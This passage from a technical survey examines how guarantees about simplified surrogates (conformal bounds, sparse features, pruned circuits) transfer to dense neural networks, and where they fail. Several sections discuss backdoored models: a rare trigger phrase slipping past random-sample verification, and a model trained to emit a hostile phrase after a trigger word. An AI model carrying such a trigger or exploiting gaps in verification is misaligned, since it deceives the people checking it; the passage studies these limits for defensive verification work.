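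With this method, precision, the share of cells declared safe that were safe, was 99.9 percent for the pendulum and 100 percent for the cart and pole. For the mountain car it was 97.9 percent, below the baseline's 99.2 percent, so the wider coverage came with more cells wrongly declared safe.

Geng and colleagues also tested their assumption that each state produces exactly one image by adding random noise to the state before generating the image. At the higher noise level in their main comparison, the trajectory method verified only 53 percent of the pendulum's safe cells and 42 percent of the mountain car's, though precision stayed above 97 percent.

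### One random start or every start

The theorem in *Bridging Dimensions* is stronger than conformal prediction can support. It states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the enlarged sets contain every trajectory of the image-based system that starts in the region, but a conformal bound covers only one new trajectory from a random start.

The proof in the appendix argues that if the difference for any trajectory satisfies the bound with the stated confidence, then the set of all trajectories does too, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the image-based controller goes badly wrong from 3 percent of the starts in a region and stays close to the small controller from the rest. The 58th smallest of 60 errors is large only if at least three calibration runs begin from bad starts, which happens about 27 percent of the time. The other 73 percent of the time, the bound is small and the enlarged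 sets leave out the bad trajectories. Under the theorem, this should happen at most 5 percent of the time. The conformal guarantee is still correct, because a new random start is bad only 3 percent of the time.

The difference matters for the verdicts on individual cells. Each calibration region for the pendulum contains 625 cells, and a 5 percent failure rate could be concentrated in about 31 of them, so a cell declared safe could fail from every start inside it. Geng and colleagues also say that setting $\alpha$ to 5 percent sets a minimum precision of 95 percent, but the 5 percent is a share of all starts, not of those in cells declared safe. The trajectory method declared only about 29 percent of the pendulum's cells safe, so failures on 5 percent of all starts could affect more than a sixth of the starts in those cells. The measured precision was far better, but the theorem does not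 guarantee it.

Another problem is that, when combining regions, the appendix uses the probability that the sets are right in at least one region, but the conclusion requires them to be right in every region. If each of 64 regions independently had a 95 percent chance of being right, all 64 would be right only about 4 percent of the time.

A single random start drawn from the whole domain needs no correction, because only one region's bound applies to it. For a claim about one new start in every region at once, the simplest correction divides the 5 percent among the 64 regions. Each region then needs at least 1,279 calibration runs to give a finite bound, or about 82,000 in total, compared with the 3,840 that Geng and colleagues used. Covering every start in a region would still require a proof, or an assumption about how quickly the gap can change between neighbouring starts.

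Two of the same researchers later worked on a related method that avoids both mistakes. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in a neural network's estimate of the machine's position, rather than the gap between two controllers. Its theorem covers one random trajectory. Since a trajectory can pass through several regions, the method gives each region its own failure rate, and these rates add up to the overall one. It allows a higher failure rate in regions with large errors, which keeps the bounds there from becoming too wide. On an image-based mountain car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this produced smaller reachable sets than an earlier method that varied the bound over time.

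### Verifying robustness through a student

The same approach has been harder to apply to robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change a classifier's choice. *Distillation based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees* (Indri, Blohm and colleagues, 2024) proposes distilling a large network into a student small enough for formal verification, proving that the student is robust, and transferring the result to the teacher. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee allows the property to fail on a small fraction of inputs and allows a small chance that the sample was misleading. The paper derives how many samples the distillation needs for such a guarantee to hold for the teacher.

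Robustness is difficult to transfer by sampling because it compares a model's outputs on two inputs, only one of which is random. A sample can show that student and teacher nearly always agree on inputs drawn from the data. But the second input is the worst one within some distance of the first, and the data distribution may almost never produce it. The teacher could match the student at nearly every sampled point and still have outputs that change sharply nearby. Indri and colleagues therefore use gradient-aligned distillation, which trains the student to match both the teacher's outputs and how they respond to small input changes. Matching gradients at a point makes a sharp change nearby less likely, but ruling one out also requires a limit on how fast the gradients can change.

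The method also severely limits the size of the student. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) reports that this method and similar ones can handle only networks with hundreds of parameters. A student that small can't imitate a large teacher closely on any complicated task.

Blohm and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the distillation proposal, dropped the student network. They sample inputs and measure the large network's confidence on each one, along with the distance to the nearest altered input that changes its choice. If no sampled input combines high confidence with fragility, meaning that a small change would alter the choice, then such inputs are rare. The guarantee holds simultaneously for every combination of confidence threshold and distance, so a user can choose both after seeing the data. Their formula requires about 6,300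 samples to show, with 95 percent confidence, that confident but fragile inputs make up at most 1 percent of the distribution. The zero-failure bound needs only 300 samples, but it covers a single combination fixed in advance.

These sample sizes do not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. The weak point is measuring the distance to the nearest harmful change, which an exact verifier can do only for small networks. For large ones, Blohm and colleagues use known attacks, which may miss a closer change. The guarantee then bounds only how often those attacks succeed, and a better attack could succeed more often.

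Work on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, has moved in the same direction. An earlier version of Hashemi and colleagues' method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one on altered versions of an image. The method then computed the small network's reachable set and enlarged it by a conformal bound on its error in imitating the large one. This worked when only a few pixels could change. When more could change, the small network became hard to train, and the verifier ran out of time or memory.

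In the 2025 version, the surrogate is the original network plus a final step that moves each output to the nearest point in a fixed region. That region is the smallest convex set containing the outputs from about 4,000 sampled alterations, after compression to fewer dimensions. The surrogate's outputs therefore always lie in a known set, and conformal prediction bounds how far the final step moves the original network's outputs. The method took 6 to 18 minutes on average for networks of 5 to 15 million parameters. For a network of 66 million parameters, Hashemi and colleagues used conformal prediction with no surrogate.

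This scales well, but the new surrogate contains the whole original network, so it is no easier to understand. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) presents *DeepPAC*, which learns a simpler model of the network's behaviour from samples, with a PAC guarantee on its accuracy, and analyses that model's robustness. Such a model can help to explain how the outputs vary near an input, though it need not resemble the network's internal computation.

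### What breaks the bound

All of these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose the models agree on a million sampled inputs, which limits the disagreement rate to 3 in a million, but one deployed prompt in a thousand comes from a kind of use missing from the sample. The models could disagree on all of those prompts, which raises the limit to about 1,003 in a million. Surrogates have diverged from their originals outside the training distribution.

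A system's own behaviour can also change its inputs. The guarantee in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) applies to the distribution set by the initial states and the control policy used to collect the data. A new policy may steer the machine into states that the old one never visited, and the calibration runs provide little evidence about those states. A language model that takes many steps on a task has the same problem, because each action affects what it reads next.

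Robust conformal prediction is a partial remedy that uses a larger bound. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) applies it to a surrogate trained on simulated trajectories, to allow for differences between simulation and reality, and the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends it for the same purpose. For example, if the change in distribution alters the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, a bound with 98 percent coverage before the change has at least 95 percent coverage after it. With 60 calibration runs, that means using the largest error instead of the 58th smallest. The 3-point limit has to come from knowledge about deployment, because the calibration sample contains no information about the change.

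Dependence between samples is easier to overlook. Sixty runs of 30 steps each are not 1,800 independent samples, because one bad start can produce errors at every later step. *Bridging Dimensions* accounts for this by taking the largest error in each run, so each run counts as one sample. For language models, the equivalent is one error per document or conversation. If a million tokens come from 1,000 documents and no document shows a failure, the upper bound on the document failure rate is 3 in 1,000. Treating the tokens as independent would make the bound look a thousand times tighter.

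Reusing the calibration sample to improve the surrogate creates a similar problem. If a developer keeps adjusting the surrogate until its error on 60 fixed runs is small, the formula no longer applies because the surrogate has been fitted to those runs. Drawing a fresh sample after the last adjustment restores the guarantee.

Adversarial inputs are the hardest case because an attacker searches for exceptions rather than sampling at random. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set may contain a new trajectory with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of reachable states. An attacker would look for the states it leaves out. The 99.9 percent coverage that Hashemi and colleagues report has the same limitation. It applies to alterations drawn at random from a permitted range, and the most harmful one may have almost no chance of being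 drawn.

A hidden trigger phrase is an extreme example. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in a billion, a random sample of a million prompts has a 99.9 percent chance of not containing it. The sample would then give the same clean result whether or not the dense model responds to the phrase. Anyone who knows the phrase can still include it in every prompt.

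## Proofs about the dense model built from sparse features

All the methods so far prove a property of a surrogate and then bound the surrogate's distance from the dense model. Another option is to prove the property directly for the dense model, using a sparse description of it as a guide, so that nothing has to transfer between models. The description suggests which parts of the computation matter, and the proof bounds how much harm the rest could do. If the description is wrong, the proven guarantee is weak but still valid.

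### Sparse features and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder to turn a layer's activations into features, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder to turn them back. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so it imitates a computation instead of only rewriting the result. A crosscoder uses a single list of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. (Gao and colleagues' bridges work like autoencoders whose features are another model's activations.)

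The reconstruction is never perfect, so a dense activation $h$ has two parts:

$$h = Du + e.$$

Here $u$ holds the feature activations, $D$ is the decoder, and $e$ is whatever the features miss. Keeping $e$ makes the account of the model exact, but $e$ is a list of hundreds or thousands of unexplained numbers that later layers also process. Dropping $e$ leaves only features, but the account then describes a different model, and any guarantee proved about that model still has to be transferred to the original.

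A proof can also use only a bound on the size of the error $e$. It still applies to the dense model, but it has to assume that the error points in the worst possible direction.

### Replacement models and error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built one model without the error and another with it. They studied an 18-layer language model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from cross-layer transcoders. Each feature takes its input from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

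Their "replacement model" drops the error, uses the features in place of every MLP, and keeps the original attention layers. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test included only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Excluding easy tokens probably lowered the figure, though excluding the original's mistakes may have raised it. Even so, this agreement is far too low for a proof about token choices. One cause is that the transcoder learns from the original's activations, but each layer of the replacement receives activations from earlier, imperfect layers.

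Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for one chosen prompt by adding back the error, the part the sparse features miss, at every layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. All activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly. In the resulting graph of the computation, the errors appear as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs of their own.

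This exactness is of little use for a guarantee because it holds for only one prompt. Computing the errors requires running the dense model on that prompt, which already shows what the model outputs. The errors are different on another prompt, and the graph doesn't show how they change because they have no inputs in it. A guarantee over a larger domain would need a bound on the errors across that domain.

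An exact match on one prompt also does not show that the two models work in the same way, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. To check the mechanisms, they changed features inside the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. When they reversed the features for a final digit of 6, it answered 98, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for the 9, it answered 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. They found that the effects of such changes generally matched their graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. These experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, so they did not test whether a change would have altered where the model attends.

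### How understanding shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the effect of the parts of the model they could not explain. They studied transformers with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. The models got 99.92 percent of them right on average.

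A compact proof here starts with a procedure that computes a number from a model's weights, and an argument that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights. Running the procedure on a particular model completes the proof and gives a minimum accuracy for that model. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

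They first worked out how one model does the task. Its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Across all their models, raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, almost regardless of which number came last in the sequence. Knowing this lets them check far fewer inputs. For example, on the sequence 5, 12, 40, 7, the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so the effect of having both 5 and 12 lies between the effects of having only one of them. If the model outputs 40 on every sequence made from 40, the final 7 and at most one other number from the original, it must also output 40 on the original. The proof therefore only has to cover sequences with at most three distinct numbers.

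Shorter proofs avoid going through all these triples by treating parts of the model separately and assuming the worst case for each part. The table gives averages over the models.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid going through all triples | 2 million | 70.2% |
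| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle a quantity that two parts of the model share. Suppose one part contributes $10y$ to the correct answer's lead and another contributes $-10y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 1 and $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum of the sum is −0.1. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −10.1, for a bound of −10.1, because it allows $y$ to be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. The better strategy first moves the average of the second part, $-10y$, to the first part, where it cancels the $10y$. Only $z$ is left, so the bound equals the true minimum of −0.1. Differential verifiers benefit from the same kind of cancellation when they track the difference between two networks.

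Gross and colleagues describe such a proof as a "pessimal ablation". When an explanation leaves out parts of a model, an ordinary ablation sets those parts to zero or to their averages, but a proof has to set them to the most harmful values they could take. This is a much harder test, and many circuits that pass the ordinary one would probably fail it.

### Testing the proofs on other models

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on 151 models that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They also validated the method on another 604 models for other sequence lengths. The mechanism they had found in one model was much the same in all 151. The bounds varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points for the 95.3 percent bound and 3.3 points for the 70.2 percent bound.

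Here, the proof strategy transfers between models. It is valid for any weights, so applying it to a new model cannot produce a false bound, and the experiment only had to show that the bounds stay tight. If a sparse surrogate's circuit suggests how a dense model does a task, a researcher could build a proof strategy on that suggestion and run it on the dense weights. The strategy would still have to be valid for the dense architecture, but the surrogate would need no error bound. Gross and colleagues did not use a surrogate because their models were small enough to interpret directly.

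The bounds also give a rough measure of how faithful an explanation is. Several proof strategies approximate the model's table of attention scores with a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose tables were closer to that pattern. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

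### Errors with no structure

Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle to such proofs. The table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices, and approximating that product by one pattern leaves only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound for the product that is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proven accuracy is trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would avoid this but make the proof longer.

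A simpler case shows why the gap is so large. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for a sum of 1. In a real network, the errors may well cancel without any short explanation, and Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common. The proof must then either include the full calculation or use the worst-case bound.

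The method used to bound the leftover errors can determine whether the proof works at all. Some strategies also approximate the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses attention. For the same models and the same approximation, the proven accuracy was 63.3 percent with a careful bound on the approximation error and 0.0003 percent with a standard, cruder bound.

As a possible solution, Gross and colleagues suggest heuristic guarantees, which would assume that unexplained errors behave typically. These guarantees would lack the certainty of a proof, because someone trying to break the model would look for inputs where the errors add up rather than cancel.

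### A proof from a crosscoder

The strategies for the four-number task were all written by hand, which nobody could do for every behaviour of a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to generate the proof from a crosscoder. This method would work on any model that has a crosscoder.

The crosscoder in this proof reads activations from every layer and produces one set of features $u$ for each input. Let $D_l$ be the decoder for layer $l$, so that $D_l u$ is the reconstruction of the dense activations $h_l$. Let $F_l$ be the dense model's own layer, with Lipschitz constant $L_l$. If the reconstruction error before the layer is at most $e_{l-1}$, the error after it is at most

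$$e_l = L_l\,e_{l-1} + \|F_l(D_{l-1}u) - D_l u\|.$$

This has the same form as the layer-by-layer recurrence for a surrogate, except that the Lipschitz constants are those of the dense model, so the deployed weights determine them.

At the last layer, $e_l$ bounds the distance between the dense model's output and the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. Adding $e_l$ to the distance between the reconstruction and the correct answer gives a bound on the dense model's loss for a given input. Averaging these bounds over a dataset gives a bound on the model's performance on that dataset.

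The encoder needs the activations of every layer, so running it would require running the dense model first. The proof avoids this by treating $u$ as a hint, checking only that $D_0u$ is close to the input and then following the recurrence. The bound is still valid if the hint is poor, but it is looser.

### Interactions between features

The second term of the recurrence compares the dense layer's output on the reconstructed activations with the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer. To reduce the computation this takes, the paper approximates the layer's output as a sum of contributions that each depend on a single feature and can be computed in advance. The difference between the layer's true output and this sum is the interaction error, which arises because the joint effect of features that are active together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

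For MLP layers, the paper gives an explicit bound on this error. At each neuron, it keeps the feature with the largest contribution and adds up the sizes of the others. Suppose three features contribute 3, 1 and −0.5 to the input of a ReLU neuron with no bias. The neuron outputs 3.5, and the largest feature alone would give 3, so the true error is 0.5. The bound is 1.5, three times too large, because adding sizes leaves out the partial cancellation between 1 and −0.5. The paper then multiplies each contribution by the size of the neuron's output weights, to account for its effect on the rest of the network.

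Most of the measurements come from TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes simple children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features and reconstructed activations at 17 points. On average, the largest feature contribution at a neuron made up only 30 percent of the total size of all contributions, so the other 70 percent would count as error in the simple bound.

Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the smaller contributions raised the largest feature's share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92 percent with an increase of about 25 percent. The trade-off looked similar for Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It was much worse for a small network that does modular addition, where reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60 percent. Each neuron in that network is known to combine at least a sine and a cosine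 signal, and both matter, so one feature per neuron cannot describe the network.

The paper also replaced the activations in one layer with their reconstruction and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Its fidelity score is 1 if the loss stays the same and 0 if the replacement increases the loss as much as deleting the MLP. In the second layer, using only the largest feature at each neuron kept 63 percent of the full reconstruction's fidelity when training included a moderate penalty, and 10 percent when it did not. A stronger penalty halved the fidelity of the full reconstruction compared with no penalty, although it raised the reconstruction error by only 20 percent.

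The bound is informative for a single MLP layer, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* states that current crosscoders leave errors too large for an informative bound on a complete network. Fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, where the features miss most of what the MLP does even before any worst-case assumption. The proof is also unfinished. It omits normalisation, covers attention only in part, and requires each contribution to depend on a single feature, whereas the largest feature at a neuron changes from token to token. According to the paper, the proof can probably be extended to allow for this variation.

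The interaction error may be more useful as a warning sign. The paper applied it to a version of the same model that had learned to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger word. Interactions were stronger than usual at the trigger and at one token of the phrase, even though the crosscoder was not trained on such text. But the signal appears only if someone runs the model on the trigger.

### Rewriting the weights

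Autoencoder errors are hard to bound partly because they depend on the input through a learned, nonlinear encoder. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the weights instead of the activations, approximating a dense weight matrix $W$ by the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$. Each unit between $A$ and $B$ connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs, so researchers can examine or ablate it much like a feature.

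The error $W - AB$ is useful for a proof because it is a fixed matrix that anyone can calculate from the weights. For an input $h$, the output is off by exactly $h(W - AB)$, so a bound on the size of $h$ gives a bound on the output error. Li, Liu and colleagues use this formula for pruned networks. Yan and colleagues do not attempt such a proof.

Replacing one matrix with sparse factors hardly changes a model's average loss. For an MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small, factors with half as many nonzero entries as the original raised the loss by 0.0009 nats per token, and factors with a quarter as many raised it by 0.008. For a matrix in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the loss changed by less than 0.0005 nats at either setting. Fitting the factors used between about 2,000 and a million tokens of text, while the transcoders and other trained replacements tested on the same Qwen matrix used 67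 to 200 million.

The weights change much more. With a quarter of the entries, the GPT-2 factors that Yan and colleagues fitted to real activations differed from the original matrix by 41.5 percent in Frobenius norm. For an activation pointing in a random direction, the output error would therefore typically be about 40 percent of the output's size. The loss stays low because real activations mostly point in directions where the factors are accurate. Factors fitted to the weights alone came closer to the original matrix, with a difference of 36.6 percent, but did worse on real text at high sparsity. The factors fitted to activations are therefore better on average but probably worse for a proof, unless the proof can also show that no activation on the domain points in directions where they are inaccurate.

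Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small at once, leaving about 32 percent as many nonzero weights. The errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90 nats per token. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44, slightly below the 3.45 of a sparse model they had trained from scratch on 140 times as much text.

That result is good for a sparse language model, but its meaning for fidelity is less clear. The further training rewarded predicting the text correctly and did not compare the model with the original GPT-2, so the loss could fall while the two models grew further apart on some inputs. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the average loss cannot guarantee agreement on every input and that different settings can produce different units from the same matrix.

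An exact factorisation avoids the error but loses the sparsity. As a control, they factored the same GPT-2 matrix exactly with standard linear algebra. Every unit then connected to almost every input and output, and the circuits for their four test tasks needed more connections. Decomposing the weights therefore still requires choosing between an exact account and a simple one.

### Connections that only add noise

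A dense model may also contain connections that serve no purpose, and removing them would simplify a proof. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It calculated the direct effect of every token, position and transcoder feature on the features and outputs it can influence, along with the weights that control attention. The resulting 331 million "virtual weights", together with a term for the transcoder's error, reproduce the original model exactly.

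Many virtual weights are by-products of compression. The model has 4,096 tokens in its vocabulary but a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, so it can't set the connection between each pair of tokens independently. For example, the largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. That pair never occurs in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

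They used two scores to find them. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much the model's output distribution changes when the weight is removed, measured as a KL divergence averaged over 537 million tokens. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when it is removed, which is negative for a harmful weight. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

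Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. These average increases are small, but the remaining 15 percent still amount to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly the original number of parameters, seriously damaged the model's performance. Turner and colleagues estimate that nearly half of all virtual weights help at least slightly. They conclude that the model is still dense when described in these terms, and that a better set of features would help more than a better score for choosing which weights to remove.

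Interference weights are a particular problem in worst-case proofs. A connection between two features that never occur together has no effect on ordinary text, but a simple bound still counts its full size. Leaving it out of the bound requires a proof that no input in the domain activates both features. Deleting it from the model produces a different model, so the proof must also bound the difference between the two models.

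Using average effects to decide what to delete is also risky if the guarantee concerns rare behaviour. If a trigger phrase never appeared in the 537 million tokens, a connection that matters only after that phrase would be among the first deleted.

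## Where a faithful-looking surrogate and its original diverge

When Gao and colleagues extract a circuit from a sparse model, they also use average effect to decide what to delete. The circuit is then a surrogate for the sparse model, which is itself a surrogate for the dense one. A proof about the circuit covers the dense model only if it transfers from the circuit to the sparse model and from the sparse model to the dense one. The first transfer is easy to overlook because every part of the circuit comes from the sparse model.

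### Pruning with learned masks

Pruning gives every node an on-off switch, called a mask. A node here is a single neuron, or a single channel that an attention or MLP block reads, writes or uses internally. Node $i$ has a learned number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays frozen at its average over the training text. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the switches, to minimise

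$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot \#\{i : \tau_i > 0\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one more node. A switch has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in $\tau_i$ usually changes nothing, so Gao and colleagues use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. After training, they search for the number of nodes that just reaches the target loss. They then rescale and shift the circuit's final scores, because the circuits are often badly calibrated, and they say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general.

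The pruning procedure was retuned for each combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. This is an extensive search for a set of nodes that gives the right answers, and the loss doesn't compare the circuit's activations with those of the full model. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ sets of 30 nodes, and some of them may do the task in a way that the full model never does.

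Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs. If a node is irrelevant to a task, giving it any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, should do no harm. They found this requirement much harder to satisfy. They defend using average values by arguing that unusual combinations of activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it.

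### Circuits for a nonsense task

Drori (2026) found in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that such combinations can help a circuit quite a lot. In this replication, part of Anthropic's fellows programme, Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. The main result held on two tasks, where every sparse model had smaller circuits than the dense model, and partly held on the third. Drori departed from the original method by setting deleted activations to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits.

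One task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. This rule makes no sense as English, and a story model has no reason to have learned it, but pruning still found a compact circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size does carry some information.

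Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In a circuit for the pronoun task, the same head spreads its attention evenly over the whole prompt. The head still works because the circuit's only remaining value channels respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else. Some nodes also changed meaning. One is negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separates questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence does not predict whether the sentence is a question.

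The most serious result for guarantees concerns prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the right answer is "her". Drori pruned using only prompts whose two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can answer correctly by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's, but the two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 89 percent of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent on same-gender ones, so it must mostly follow the first name.

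Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so they had picked up the rule about the second name. A solver could correctly prove that such a circuit handles every opposite-gender prompt, but someone who applied the circuit's rule from that proof to same-gender prompts would predict the opposite of what the full model does. The circuits also disagreed with one another, so pruning several times and comparing the results on new kinds of prompt is an easy way to catch the problem.

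Normalisation explains part of this. Deleting nodes reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, and the last normalisation step magnifies what remains. A few nodes that contribute only slightly in the full model can therefore determine the circuit's output. When Drori froze the normalisation factors at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller model, so freezing does not solve the problem.

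### Whether the fault lies in the pruning

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. Setting activations to zero may have made the problem worse. Drori thinks using average values instead might have given more faithful circuits, though this would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

Gao and colleagues also have evidence that a pruned circuit can accurately describe the full model. They used their bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict failures of the unpruned sparse model. The quote circuit's attention query looked constant, so they tested fixing it at a constant value on all kinds of training text, well beyond the circuit's task. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the corresponding attention output. On general text, the simplification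 therefore loses about 18 percent of what that output contributes.

Stricter pruning might prevent many of the failures. Suppose two nodes outside a circuit affect the score of the right answer, one raising it by 5 and the other lowering it by 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so ordinary pruning treats both as irrelevant, even though deleting only one would change the score by 5. One reply to Drori's post therefore recommends deleting random subsets of the discarded nodes, or letting an adversary choose the most damaging subset.

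Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply this idea to weights. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces, about 10,000 of which turned out to be in use. For each piece at each token, a separate network estimates an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by some number $m$, where

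$$g \le m \le 1,$$

and the model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of values. A piece with importance 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. Nobody can check all the combinations, so training uses random ones together with ones that an adversary finds by gradient ascent.

On average, about 205 pieces counted as important at each token. With random ablations of the rest, the loss was 2.84 nats per token, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Ablations chosen by the adversary did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can change the output completely.

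Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this but do not aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can exploit noise in thousands of inactive pieces. A guarantee about outputs does not require it, because the deployed model has every piece switched fully on and the proof only needs to bound the difference between that one setting and the circuit. Robustness to partial ablation matters more for claims about mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues think that subnetworks found by earlier mask-learning methods, which tested only the masks they had learned, are unlikely to have this robustness.

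### Agreement on right answers and on errors

A circuit that agrees with its model on nearly every prompt may still fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026) measured agreement separately on the prompts a model gets right and those it gets wrong. One of their tasks was indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Sutter and colleagues also used, for which they tested one GPT-2 small circuit found by hand and several found automatically. The circuits, including one trained to match the model's full output distribution, gave the model's answer on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong.

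A high overall agreement score can hide disagreement on the prompts the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right on 99 percent of prompts, and a circuit agrees with it on 99 percent of those and on 30 percent of the rest. Their overall agreement is 98.3 percent, yet the circuit fails to reproduce 70 percent of the model's errors. Those errors matter most for a guarantee, which is a claim that certain errors never happen. A proof that the circuit never makes a particular error could be correct even though the model makes that error.

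### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The same thing can happen when researchers simplify a model without deleting any of its parts. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of the next closing bracket. They scored the models only on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket.

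The two-layer models were perfect on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On sequences with deeper nesting, they were right about 75 percent of the time.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second attention layer in three ways. The first kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most. The second grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each key or query with the centre of its cluster. They fitted both to 1,000 training sequences. The third made the head attend only to the position with the highest score, which required no data.

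With four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100 percent of cases with familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns and depths, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, mostly because it did worse. Even with eight directions, it failed on some sequences 11 or 12 levels deep that the original handled correctly. The few strongest directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed on harder sequences.

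By contrast, the simplified model that attends to a single position slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting, though the two matched closely on familiar and unfamiliar patterns. A proof about this simplified model could therefore cover inputs on which the original fails.

Doing worse than the original is the safer kind of error for a surrogate when the property to be proved requires skill, as matching brackets does, because the proof will fail. But if the property is that the model never gives dangerous instructions, the surrogate may satisfy it only because it lacks a skill the original has.

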